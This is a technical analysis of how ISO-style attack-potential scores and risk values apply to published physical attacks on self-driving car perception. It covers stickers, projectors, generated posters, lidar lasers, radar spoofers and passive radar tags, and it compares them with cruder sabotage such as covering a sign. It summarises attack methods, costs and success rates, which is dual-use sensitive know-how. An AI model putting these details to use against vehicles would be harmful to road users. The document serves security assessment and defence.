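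**Blinding.** The simplest way to blind a vehicle camera is to shine a strong light into it. Kühr and colleagues gave one such attack a risk value of 4, because it needs standard equipment, little skill and no knowledge of the system. Of the three other blinding attacks, one has a value of 5 and uses infrared light, which the camera registers but people cannot see. The anti-filming system from 2005 has a value of 3, with high feasibility but only moderate impact. The third attack has a value of 2 and counts as white-box, although a bright enough light saturates a camera whatever detection model is used. A small test in the same study suggests that a camera that combines several exposures may be harder to blind.

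Sticker and projector attacks score differently more because of the knowledge of the item they require than because of the medium they use. A projector attack that required white-box knowledge would score 21 or 22 points instead of 10 or 11, and its risk value would fall from 5 to 3. A sticker attack that required no inside knowledge would usually have high feasibility.

Practical constraints also cast doubt on the high ratings for light attacks. Ji and colleagues argue that attacks with projectors and special lamps work from a distance and leave no trace, but are costly to deploy and depend heavily on lighting conditions. The equipment factor covers the cost, but the tested distance does not account for daylight or the need for the projector to be running when the car arrives. If an analyst used the standard's window of opportunity factor and rated it as difficult, the projector attack would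 score 4 + 6 + 10 = 20, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3.

Some newer attacks avoid this problem. Gupta and Passerone describe retroreflective patches that are inconspicuous in daylight but mislead sign recognition at night, when the car's own headlights light them up. As with an ordinary sticker, the attacker can leave before the car arrives.

### Recalculating one printed pattern

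One attack in the static class uses a printed pattern that can cover a whole object or appear as stickers on part of it. Kühr and colleagues scored it as a white-box attack (11) that uses standard equipment (0), was tested from under 10 metres (1) and needs multiple experts (8). The total is 20, the lowest score in the low-feasibility band. With a major impact, the risk value is 2.

The total is on the boundary, so small changes in the assumptions can change the rating. Each row of the table changes only the assumptions listed in it, except that the follower is again a layman with public knowledge. All risk values come from the standard's example matrix.

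| Assumption | Total | Feasibility | Risk value at major impact | Risk value at severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Kühr and colleagues scored it | 20 | Low | 2 | 3 |
| Up to six months of work counted | 37 | Very low | 1 | 2 |
| Tested from more than 10 m | 19 | Medium | 3 | 4 |
| One expert instead of several | 18 | Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Grey-box instead of white-box | 14 | Medium | 3 | 4 |
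| Black-box instead of white-box | 9 | High | 4 | 5 |
| Follower with the finished pattern | 1 | High | 4 | 5 |

Moving the camera from nine metres to eleven during the test would raise the risk value from 2 to 3, even with the same sticker and attacker. The "one expert" row is probably more realistic than the original score, since a printed pattern mainly takes expertise in one field. Counting up to a month of preparation would add 4 points, and the feasibility would stay low.

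The follower's score of 1 raises the risk value by two levels. This score assumes that the pattern works on the car in question, which the original experiments often cannot show. Kühr and colleagues point out that many researchers tested their attacks on existing datasets, in simulations or with unsuitable cameras. For all four rolling-shutter attacks with a risk value of 4, the researchers used smartphone cameras. One of the projector attacks with a risk value of 5 was tested on a consumer camera whose image sensor has about ten times the area of a phone's. Vehicle cameras have different lenses and color filters, and often combine several exposures, so results from a phone may not apply to them.

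### Published attacks on production cars

After simulating the drive past an altered stop sign, Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on commercially available cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, reports the results. The attacks targeted commercial traffic sign recognition, which reads signs and shows them to the driver or passes them to a driving function.

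Only two of the 30 test combinations across four production cars succeeded, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car.

One likely reason for the low rate is that three of the four cars store a sign in memory once the camera has recognized it. If the camera recognizes a stop sign at 40 metres, the system retains the sign even if the camera cannot detect it at 20 metres. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent recognition during the whole approach, whereas creating a false sign may require only one successful recognition.

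To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose that the car takes ten independent images and remembers any sign it recognizes in at least one of them. A pattern that hides a sign in 90% of images would then hide it in all ten images in about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). If the camera recognizes a false sign in 48% of images, it would recognize that sign at least once in more than 99% of approaches. The actual difference is probably smaller, because consecutive images from a real camera are not independent and a system may require several detections before it accepts a sign.

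These results rule out the simplest follower, and the score of 1, for most of the tested combinations. An attacker who adapts a pattern or develops a new one can still get a high feasibility rating, as the black-box developer does with a score of 11.

For the car with the vulnerable stop-sign function, the follower's score is valid and the feasibility is high. The attacks' failure on other cars does not justify a lower rating, because attack feasibility describes the effort needed to attack a particular item, not the share of all cars that an attack can fool.

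The tests also bear on the 0 points for knowledge that Kühr and colleagues gave black-box attacks. That score is reasonable if an attack works on a system that the attack's developers could not inspect. If patterns from public models fail on a production car, an attacker may need information about the model that car uses, which would justify a higher score. The correct knowledge score for a black-box attack can therefore differ between cars.

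### Natural-looking patterns on two commercial systems

In November 2025, a team that included two researchers from Wang's 2023 simulations reported much better results with a new kind of false sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create pictures that look like street art or advertising but that a camera system recognizes as a traffic sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, and would not have to touch a real sign.

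The method starts from a text description or a reference image and adjusts the generated picture until a detector detects the desired sign in it. Ma and colleagues used the freely available detector YOLO v5 for this step. Generating a picture took 27 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two older methods. The team printed the pictures as 60 by 60 centimetre posters.

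In outdoor tests at distances up to 30 metres, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames on average. It reported the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. It reported the false 5 km/h speed limit in more than 96% of frames in all light conditions.

The posters also worked on detectors the team had not used to create them. When the team filmed the false stop sign on a sunny day, its success rate on six other detectors ranged from 64% to 100%. Older patterns often did not work well on other detectors. In a digital comparison, one had a success rate of 98.6% on the model it was made for but at most 20.4% on any other detector.

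The team then drove two cars from leading brands, both kept anonymous, past the posters, which stood either directly ahead or to the side. One car does not recognize stop signs, so the tests mainly used the 5 km/h limit. One car was also tested with a false "children crossing" sign. The team did ten runs per scenario on a sunny afternoon. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure that it no longer stored the previous sign. An observer in the back seat counted a run as a success if the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central display. This happened in 97% of runs.

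The 97% and Wang's 6.67% are compatible. Ma and colleagues tested a newer attack on two cars and tried only to add signs, which is easier if a system stores what it detects. They did not report testing older patterns on the same two cars, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the new method and how much from more susceptible cars. Results from two cars in good light are also weak evidence about the rest of the market.

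A low feasibility rating is hard to defend for those two cars. Under Annex G, an expert who rebuilt the method from the paper within a month would score 11, the same as the black-box developer of the sticker, and someone with a finished poster would score 1. Both totals fall in the high feasibility band.

Ma and colleagues designed their attack as white-box and tested it at up to 30 metres. Under the scoring rules of Kühr and colleagues, its feasibility rating depends on whether the analyst follows the white-box label. If so, with one expert and standard equipment, the attack would score 11 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 17, which is medium, and the 11 points are for knowledge of the system. Scoring that knowledge as public, because the detector was freely available, reduces the total to 6 and raises the rating to high.

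The risk value also depends on what the car does with the sign. The commercial tests measured only what the cars displayed. A wrong number on a dashboard may only annoy the driver, which gives a risk value of 1, but the value can reach 5 if the car uses the number to control its speed and brakes sharply on a motorway. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation, with a false stop sign. The car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with their poster and in none with the older patterns, which it recognized only at close range, too late to affect its driving.

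For the driverless taxi at the junction, a manufacturer should treat the missing stop sign and the false speed limit as separate threat scenarios. If the taxi stores the signs it detects, an attacker needs a pattern that hides the stop sign throughout the approach, and the published evidence gives the manufacturer some grounds to test whether a rating below high is justified. Storing signs also makes a false sign easier to establish, so the manufacturer cannot use it to justify a low rating for both scenarios.

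## How lidar and radar attacks score

Lidar and radar attacks are a better test of the attack-potential approach than sticker attacks, because the effort they require varies much more. Some need a laser system that tracks a moving car, while others need only a suitable object beside the road.

### How the sensors measure distance

A lidar calculates distance as *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between firing a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from an object 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the measured point by 1.5 metres. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which presents a lidar chip with built-in defences, an ordinary lidar cannot tell an echo from other light that arrives while its receiver is open.

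Most automotive radars transmit a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily during a short sweep, called a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two is the beat frequency *f*, and the distance is

*d* = *cTf*/2*B*,

where *T* is the duration of the chirp and *B* the range of frequencies it covers. If a chirp covers 1 GHz in 50 microseconds, a car 30 metres ahead produces a beat frequency of 4 MHz. The radar calculates the car's speed from small phase shifts between successive chirps.

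Neither calculation checks where the signal came from, so an attacker can forge or mask an echo, possibly without a transmitter. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) notes that radar systems usually treat reflections as natural, even though someone may have designed the reflecting surface to mislead them.

### From the laboratory to a moving car

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues report a laboratory attack on a stationary Velodyne VLP-16, an older rotating lidar. They could reliably place about 60 false points in its point cloud. These were too few to look like a car, so they computed a pattern that exploited a weakness in the detection model of Baidu's Apollo software. Later surveys put the false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle (*Security and Privacy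 in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021)) and the success rate at 75% (*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020)).

With better equipment, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, placed more than 6,000 false points on the same lidar model from up to 10 metres away. A nearby vehicle produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker with this equipment can imitate one directly and does not have to find a weakness in the detection model, which was one of the steps that took expertise in 2019.

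However, the study showed that a result on one lidar is a poor guide to others. The team examined nine models and measured the injection of false points on seven of them. They could place a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. On a lidar with an unusual wavelength, they affected just 28 points because they had no suitable laser. An analyst should count that result under equipment, since it would no longer hold for an attacker who obtained the right laser.

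None of these tests involved a car at normal driving speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented the first that did in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025. The table compares it with some of the earlier physical tests they list.

| Year | Effect on the lidar | Speed of the target | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
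| 2015 | False points | Stationary | 1 m |
| 2017 | Missing points | Stationary | 5 m |
| 2021 | False points | 0.4 km/h | 4 m |
| 2023 | Missing points | 5 km/h | 10 m |
| 2023 | Both | Driving parallel to the attacker | 15 m |
| 2024 | Both | Stationary | 10 m |
| 2025 | Both | 60 km/h | 110 m |

*Navigating Threats* (2024) describes the 2023 test in which the attacker's and victim's cars drove at similar speeds, so the attacker's aim hardly had to change. Aiming from the roadside is harder. At 100 metres, an error of one degree moves the beam by about 1.7 metres, enough to miss the sensor. The 2025 system therefore located the lidar and turned towards it automatically.

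The team placed this system 2 metres from the driving lane on a private road and tried to hide a pedestrian who stood 10 metres from it. A car with a lidar on its roof approached at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. Against a lidar that randomizes its pulse timing, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at every speed while the car was more than 20 metres away. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detects a pedestrian at that distance can barely stop in time.

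The results for a second lidar, which also checks for a "fingerprint" in its returning pulses, are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h the attack succeeded 100% of the time beyond 40 metres, 87% between 30 and 40 metres, and 50% between 20 and 30 metres. But in the closest of these ranges the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack, so the 50% is no evidence that the attack had any effect there. The attack had a clear effect between 30 and 40 metres, where misses rose from 47% to 87%.

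Sato and colleagues also tested a small self-driving vehicle running the open-source software Autoware. It hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h when the attack hid the car, and it stopped in front of a nonexistent wall when driving at 15 km/h. This vehicle used an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern and detected objects with lidar alone. A person drove in the tests at 60 km/h, which measured only what the detector reported.

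The evidence is therefore strong that an attacker who knows the sensor's height in advance can hide an object from some current lidars at urban speeds on a straight, flat road. The evidence that this can cause a crash at those speeds is weaker, and the team says robotaxi operators may have their own countermeasures.

### What randomization and fingerprinting change

Timing randomization varies when the lidar fires each pulse, so an attacker cannot predict the next one. Pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a recognizable pattern, and the lidar rejects echoes that do not match it. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also affect attacks.

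In the nine-lidar study, Sato and colleagues modelled the effects they had measured and applied them to recorded driving data. Without randomization, five detection models reported a false vehicle in 80% to 100% of cases. With the randomization used in five commercial lidars, the attack's average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%, depending on the model. The training data had an even larger effect. One type of detector still reported the false vehicle in every case after training on the public nuScenes dataset, but in only 10% of cases on average after training on Apollo's data. A manufacturer therefore cannot claim the benefit of randomization from the lidar's data sheet alone.

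Randomization gives much less protection against attacks that hide an object, because the attacker can flood the lidar with pulses without knowing when it fires. In the same study, this removed five parked cars from the detection results for more than 10 seconds. For hidden objects, randomization reduced the modelled success rate by 35% on average and fingerprinting by 63%. For false vehicles, fingerprinting at the level of a current product reduced it by only 3%.

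None of the five attack-potential factors captures these differences well. The random timing does not fit under confidential knowledge of the item, because the lidar chooses it anew for each pulse and no document or employee could reveal it. Randomization mostly changes whether the attack works, which the factors do not measure. The score stays the same if randomization only makes the attack less reliable, but if it blocks every published way of creating a false vehicle, the only attack left to score is that of the first attacker to use a new method.

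The two effects also belong to different threat scenarios. In a car with randomized timing, a false vehicle could warrant a lower feasibility rating than a missing pedestrian.

More recent work suggests that neither feature is decisive. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack on the software that works out the vehicle's position. The attack requires a known scan pattern and may be less effective against lidars with randomization or fingerprinting, which supports the lower rating for attacks that need precise false points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC*, however, cites adaptive attacks that still hide objects from lidars with timing fingerprints. Its own design assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works but cannot predict the random values for each shot. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) assumes that flooding will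 succeed. It describes the resulting point cloud as almost pure noise and tries to recover the scene from the raw light signal instead.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference, rather than a laser, to disturb a lidar's internal circuits. An analyst would list this as a separate attack path because randomizing the laser pulses does not necessarily protect those circuits.

### Scoring a roadside laser

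Suppose an attacker wants to hide a pedestrian from a driverless car that approaches at 60 km/h and relies on a lidar with randomized timing. The impact is severe. The first attacker has to develop the laser and the aiming system, while a later attacker can rebuild them from a published description.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one month: 4 |
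| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 7 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 34, very low | 18, medium |
| Risk value | 2 | 4 |

Knowledge scores 0 because an attacker can flood the sensor without knowing its internal scan pattern. The attacker can set up beside a public road, but needs a straight stretch and some time there with conspicuous equipment. The "Moderate" rating for window of opportunity is a compromise between this access and the 6.6 seconds a car at 60 km/h takes to cover 110 metres.

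If the equipment were specialized, the first attacker's total would still be 31, so the rating would stay very low. The follower's rating is much less stable, as the table below shows. Each row changes only the assumptions named in it.

| Follower's circumstances | Total | Feasibility | Risk value at severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| As scored above | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Needs experts in several fields | 20 | Low | 3 |
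| Needs bespoke equipment to defeat fingerprinting | 21 | Low | 3 |
| Has a difficult window of opportunity | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Needs up to six months | 31 | Very low | 2 |
| Uses standard equipment | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Is proficient and gets a working device ready within a week | 12 | High | 5 |

The case that this attack needs several experts is stronger than for a sticker, because the system combines optics, electronics and tracking software. But someone following good instructions would not have to design any of these and might manage alone.

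The cost suggests a less demanding equipment category. The parts of the 2025 system cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop about $11,400. ENISA's price limits for smart-card attacks would make this specialized equipment, since the total exceeds €10,000. But Sato and colleagues say that, with some engineering effort, a far cheaper device could replace the most expensive instrument. The total would then be around $7,400, which counts as standard equipment. This alone does not change the follower's medium rating.

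In the fingerprinting row, higher hardware requirements raise the total to 21 and lower the risk value from 4 to 3. The attack also uses rough knowledge of the lidar's scan timing, which the team calls "gray-box". This knowledge should not earn points for secret information, because the attacker gets it by observing the lidar's light on the road.

### Active radar spoofing

Radar attacks that use a transmitter have a similar timing problem. Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a software-defined radio to make a radar report a vehicle ahead that seemed to brake hard. The false distance and speed changed together as they would for a real car. A target whose distance changed at a rate that didn't match its reported speed would be easier to reject.

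Researchers disagree about how much skill radar spoofing takes. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports successful over-the-air attacks on automotive-grade radars and considers them relatively easy to carry out. It found that an attacker did not have to synchronize with the victim radar and could easily hide an object behind noise that resembled the radar's own chirps. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, consider it difficult to track and deceive a moving radar, especially with off-the-shelf radar equipment. The attacker has to estimate the radar's signal very accurately and correct for clock errors and relative movement. They proposed methods for this but tested them only in simulation.

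Hiding a target with noise takes less control than creating a false car that moves plausibly for several seconds. An analyst can therefore justify rating the required expertise as "proficient" for some jamming attacks and "expert" for a convincing false target.

Radar spoofing was also harder until recently because the attacker usually had to know the radar's settings. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) classes most earlier attacks as white-box for this reason. The system described in *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) removed much of this requirement by estimating the settings from the radar's own transmissions, and it could add, remove or move detected objects. According to TechRadar's *Ghost in a car shell*, the system identifies the settings within a quarter of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 4 metres.

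This reduces the score for knowledge of the item from possibly 7 or 11 points to 0. The manufacturer therefore should not rely on keeping radar settings confidential if the radar broadcasts them whenever it operates. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* recommends randomly changing frequencies, which might make an estimate of these settings useless before the attacker can act on it.

The first attacker to hide a stationary car from a radar-based emergency braking system needs up to six months (17), expert skills (6), only public knowledge (0), a moderate window of opportunity near the road (4) and specialized equipment (4). The total is 31, which means very low attack feasibility. A follower who rebuilds the published system within a month scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18, or medium feasibility, the same as the follower with the laser.

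### Radar tags and other passive objects

A passive attack changes the echo without transmitting anything. In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) attached tags made of common commercial materials to objects. Depending on the material, a tag absorbs the radar's signal, reflects it strongly or changes its polarization, which can hide a real object or create a false one. In tests across 20 environments, the attack succeeded up to 97% of the time against distance measurements, 96% against angle and 91% against speed. They report that it costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as earlier radar attacks.

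The attacker needs general information about the radar's signal, such as its frequency, but not details of its software. Chen and colleagues consider this information easy to find in public documents. As with a sticker, the attacker can leave before the victim arrives, so they don't have to aim or synchronize anything. A follow-up paper, *mmVanish*, extends the hiding attack to several radars.

It is less certain how well these results apply to a car. *MetaWave* uses 24 GHz sensors as its examples, whereas many current automotive radars work at around 77 GHz. The absorbing material is specified for 18 to 40 GHz. In one preliminary test, it hid a standard metal reflector four metres from a sensor, which is much easier than hiding a whole car from a radar approaching at speed. A reflective tag is likely to work over a wider range of frequencies, but the manufacturer would still have to test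 it on the car.

If the tags do work, their scores are close to those of a sticker. A first attacker who needs up to six months scores 17 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for public knowledge, 1 for an easy window of opportunity and 0 for standard equipment. The total is 24, which means low attack feasibility. A proficient attacker who later makes and places tags from a published design within a week scores 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, which means high feasibility.

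Lidar has cheap attacks of this kind too. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes a specially shaped object that hid the car it was mounted on from lidar perception with an 80% success rate. If someone repeating the attack can print the object from a published file and mount it on their own car, the attack would score about the same as the radar tag.

### Do the scores separate cheap attacks from demanding ones?

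The table combines the scores for the laser, the radar transmitter and the radar tag. All the scores assume severe impact and an attack that works on the car being assessed.

| Attack | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside laser against lidar | 34, very low, risk value 2 | 18, medium, risk value 4 |
| Transmitter against radar | 31, very low, risk value 2 | 18, medium, risk value 4 |
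| Passive tag against radar | 24, low, risk value 3 | 5, high, risk value 5 |

The method separates these attacks better than it separates different stickers. Among followers, the laser and the transmitter score 13 points higher than the tag and 17 higher than a copied sticker. The gap comes from time, expertise, access and equipment together, so it does not depend on a single debatable factor such as knowledge of the detection model.

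The order also agrees in part with Gupta and Passerone, who rated attacks on radar as at least as demanding as attacks on lidar. This ranking assumes that the radar attacker uses a software-defined radio. A passive tag would reverse it, because using a tag takes less capability than a laser attack on lidar. A TARA should therefore rate each attack path separately instead of giving each sensor a single rating.

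In the PRISSMA threat report, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues collect known threats, including those to external sensors, and select the ones for which the French project has to validate countermeasures. A test team can use this selection to decide what to cover, but it doesn't estimate the attacker's effort as an attack-potential score does. The report's asset "sensor data" also includes data from roadside units, some of which have their own lidar or radar. An attacker could aim a laser at a roadside lidar without tracking it, so the older tests on stationary sensors would be more relevant to it than to a car's lidar.

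The scores still depend as much on the attacker as on the attack. Publishing the laser system lowers its score by 16 points, about the same as the difference between a copied laser attack and a copied sticker. The difference in ratings among copied attacks could also disappear quickly. The copied laser attack scores 18, only 5 points above the limit for high feasibility, and a proficient person with a ready-made device would score 12, which is within the high range. A manufacturer that relies on the medium rating would therefore have to review it when such devices become available, even if the lidar has not changed.

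## Easier sabotage, number of victims and detection

An attack-potential score does not show whether cruder sabotage would do the same harm, how many cars the attack could reach, or whether a car would detect it. These factors also have little or no effect on the risk value.

### Removing the sign instead

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction could put a bag over the stop sign or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always hides the sign. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, also considers covering or removing the sign easier than an adversarial attack, and argues that researchers should compare the economics of their attacks with those of such alternatives.

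Breier and Hou give this kind of objection a precise form. They describe an attack path *P* by the levels it requires of the five attack-potential factors, *v*(*P*), and by the set of damage scenarios it can cause, *C*(*P*). A path *P*′ dominates *P* if

*C*(*P*′) ⊇ *C*(*P*) and *v*(*P*′) ≤ *v*(*P*) in every factor.

The easier path must therefore cause at least the same damage and require no more of any factor. As long as the easier path exists, the dominated path cannot raise the risk, because the threat scenario takes the highest feasibility rating of all its paths. Breier and Hou wrote the definition for attacks on chips, but nothing in it is specific to chips.

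The table compares some perception attacks with cruder acts. The scores for the stickers and the laser come from the earlier examples, and those for the bag and the dropped object are estimates on the same scale.

| Act | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bag over the sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attach a copied sticker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
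| Develop a new black-box sticker | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Drop an object on the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rebuild a published laser system | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

The bag takes less effort than a new sticker and the same effort as a copied one. Equal effort is enough for the bag to dominate, so whether it does depends on how much damage each attack causes.

The effort comparison can fail, however, if people notice a covered sign so quickly that the attacker has to time the attack carefully. The bag's window of opportunity might then be moderate (4 points). It would need more of one factor than the new sticker and would no longer dominate it, even though its total of 4 would still be far below the sticker's 11. The comparison requires dominance because dominance holds on any company's scale, whereas a comparison of totals depends on the points that Annex G assigns.

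The objection holds for the collision at the junction. The driverless taxi has no map entry for the stop sign, so it drives on whether a sticker or a bag hides the sign. But the sticker adds no risk only because the risk is already at its maximum: covering the sign with a bag has high feasibility, which gives a risk value of 5 at severe impact.

A team that relies on the objection must therefore include the bag in its analysis. It may be reluctant to, because a detector that reports no sign where none is visible has worked correctly, and missing signs seem like a matter for safety engineers. But without the bag, the analysis contains no easier attack path that could make the sticker irrelevant.

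Breier and Hou call dominance remediable if a control in the item can remove the easier path or make it hard enough. Otherwise it is inherent. For example, an attacker might disturb a chip so that a control unit keeps resetting, but could also disable the unit by flooding its network segment, which exploits a weakness in the network protocol. Dominance also counts as inherent if the manufacturer has retained the risk of the easier path. The same cybersecurity claim then covers both paths.

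A manufacturer can counter the bag's advantage over the sticker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* notes that self-driving cars must already cope with signs that have blown over or are missing. The manufacturer could add map data, or make the car slow down wherever it cannot rule out crossing traffic. Either measure would help against both the bag and a sticker that hides the sign. The team should then assess the sticker again, because a pattern that makes the stop sign look like a different sign could still cause trouble if the car gives its camera priority over its map.

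### Where the damage differs

An image that looks normal to people can cause damage that cruder sabotage cannot. Ma and colleagues argue that their street-art pictures break no traffic regulations and are unlikely to alert drivers or the authorities. If a car reads such a picture as a stop sign and brakes on an open road, the driver behind sees no reason to stop and may hit the car. A counterfeit stop sign might take just as little effort to put up, but the driver behind would see it too and expect the car to brake. The counterfeit does not cause the same damage scenario, so an attacker may still have reason to use the picture.

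Covering a sign, for example by putting a bag over a stop sign, also causes only one kind of error, in which the car ignores the sign. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that an attacker with controlled light can choose among several false readings, depending on the original sign, and use them to make a car speed up, brake suddenly or ignore the sign.

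The number of victims also depends on how long the sabotage goes undetected. Human drivers are likely to notice a covered stop sign, and somebody will uncover it. An inconspicuous sticker that leaves the sign readable to them may stay there long enough to cause several collisions among driverless cars. *SLAP* (2020), however, argues that a sticker would make passengers suspicious, because it affects every passing vehicle and they would notice cars no longer obeying the sign. It proposes a projector instead, which an attacker can use against chosen vehicles without touching the sign.

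The bag still dominates the projector despite this selectivity, because it can make the chosen car crash, and other cars too, and so causes at least as much damage. The extra victims are a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Dominance identifies the path that sets the rating but does not predict which path an attacker would prefer.

The result for a false lidar obstacle depends on the road. In a city street, anyone can stop a driverless taxi by standing in front of it. The taxi has to stop for pedestrians, so this path inherently dominates a laser attack that only stops the taxi. It also dominates the attack in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which pedestrians on the pavement wear T-shirts with a pattern that cars misread as a stop sign. These pedestrians can end the attack by moving apart. Stepping into the road would be more reliable, since some of the misreadings in the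 study did not make the car stop. It would also be more dangerous, but none of the five factors measures the danger to the attacker.

An object dropped in front of a car on a motorway could make the car brake hard, and the vehicle behind might run into it. If the damage scenario says no more than this, dropping an object is an easier way to cause the same damage than using a laser to create a false obstacle. But the drivers behind may see a real object and react to it, whereas a false obstacle makes one chosen car brake on a road that looks clear to everyone else. If the damage scenario depends on surprising the other drivers in this way, dropping an object is not an equivalent attack.

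Blinding a human driver with a bright light is about as easy as blinding a camera, and in a car that relies on its driver, both can lead to the same crash. For such cars, the objection that camera attacks are irrelevant because drivers can be dazzled has some force. It does not apply to a driverless taxi, which has no driver to blind.

### How many cars an attack reaches

In 2015, researchers took control of an unmodified car over its cellular connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A sticker on a road sign has a much smaller reach. If people put copies of it on *a* signs, *n* susceptible cars pass each sign before somebody removes the sticker, and each car misreads the sign with probability *s*, the expected number of misreadings is *a* × *n* × *s*. Ten signs, 200 susceptible cars per sign and a 10% success rate would give 200 misreadings. Somebody has to print a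 sticker and put it up for each further sign, but once a pattern is public, people in many cities can copy it without coordinating.

The standard does not require an assessment to record this difference. ISO describes cybersecurity engineering from the perspective of a single item, and the safety levels do not depend on the number of victims, so one life-threatening injury and ten are both rated severe.

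A company can add the missing information by rating the damage to other stakeholders, such as a fleet operator, alongside the harm to road users. Bühl recommends this in *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, an article from a maker of TARA software, and notes that the same defect causes entirely different damage in one vehicle and in a fleet of ten thousand. But he warns that if two analysts count different stakeholders, their impact ratings are no longer comparable, and nobody will notice because each analysis looks consistent on its own.

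*Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments* (Fowler and Maple, 2022) proposes the number of affected vehicles as an additional impact factor. It derives example thresholds from the 33 million cars licensed in the United Kingdom in June 2021.

| Affected vehicles | Impact |
|---|---|
| 1 million or more | Severe |
| 300,000 to under 1 million | Major |
| 25,000 to under 300,000 | Moderate |
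| Under 25,000 | Negligible |

These thresholds suit network flaws better than perception attacks. The 27 incidents that Fowler and Maple collected include projected "ghost images" that make cars react. They class these as affecting several manufacturers, which could mean a severe impact under their scheme. This classification counts every car that would react to the projection, although only those that pass the projector are in danger. Conversely, a service with 3,000 driverless taxis would be rated negligible on this factor even if every taxi passed the altered stop sign each day.

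The factor can also inflate a risk. According to Bühl, the usual practice is to take the highest rating across all impact categories. Suppose a false speed limit only annoys drivers, but the car model has sold a million units. The impact would rise from negligible to severe and, at high feasibility, the risk value from 1 to 5. A company that uses the factor should estimate how many cars one attack is likely to reach, and should probably record that number separately from the injuries.

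Harm can also spread from a single car. Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues, in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, criticize the standard for rating impact at the boundary of the vehicle. In one of their simulations, a compromised communication unit causes sudden braking and a chain of collisions. They count two outcomes in severity class S3, four in S2 and one in S1. A false lidar obstacle could set off a similar chain, because the traffic behind would react to the braking, whatever its cause. The risk value would not change, however, since one S3 outcome already makes the safety impact severe.

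Breier and Hou keep scale out of the impact rating to avoid counting it twice. In their terms, a hardware attack has extended "leverage" if, for example, it reveals a secret that many units share. Similarly, a published sticker pattern may work on every car with the same detector, although somebody still has to place each copy.

### Ease and likelihood

Attack feasibility measures how easy an attack is, not how likely somebody is to try it, so dropping an object on a motorway scores 1 point whether it happens every day or once in ten years. Fowler and Maple instead start from the more familiar formula that risk is likelihood times impact.

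UL's *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide from a testing and certification company, explains that the standard considers what is technically possible and ignores the attacker's motivation. This is reasonable because, as UL points out, manufacturers cannot foresee the motives or abilities of future attackers, and a car may stay on the road for well over a decade. A new attack also has no history from which to estimate its frequency.

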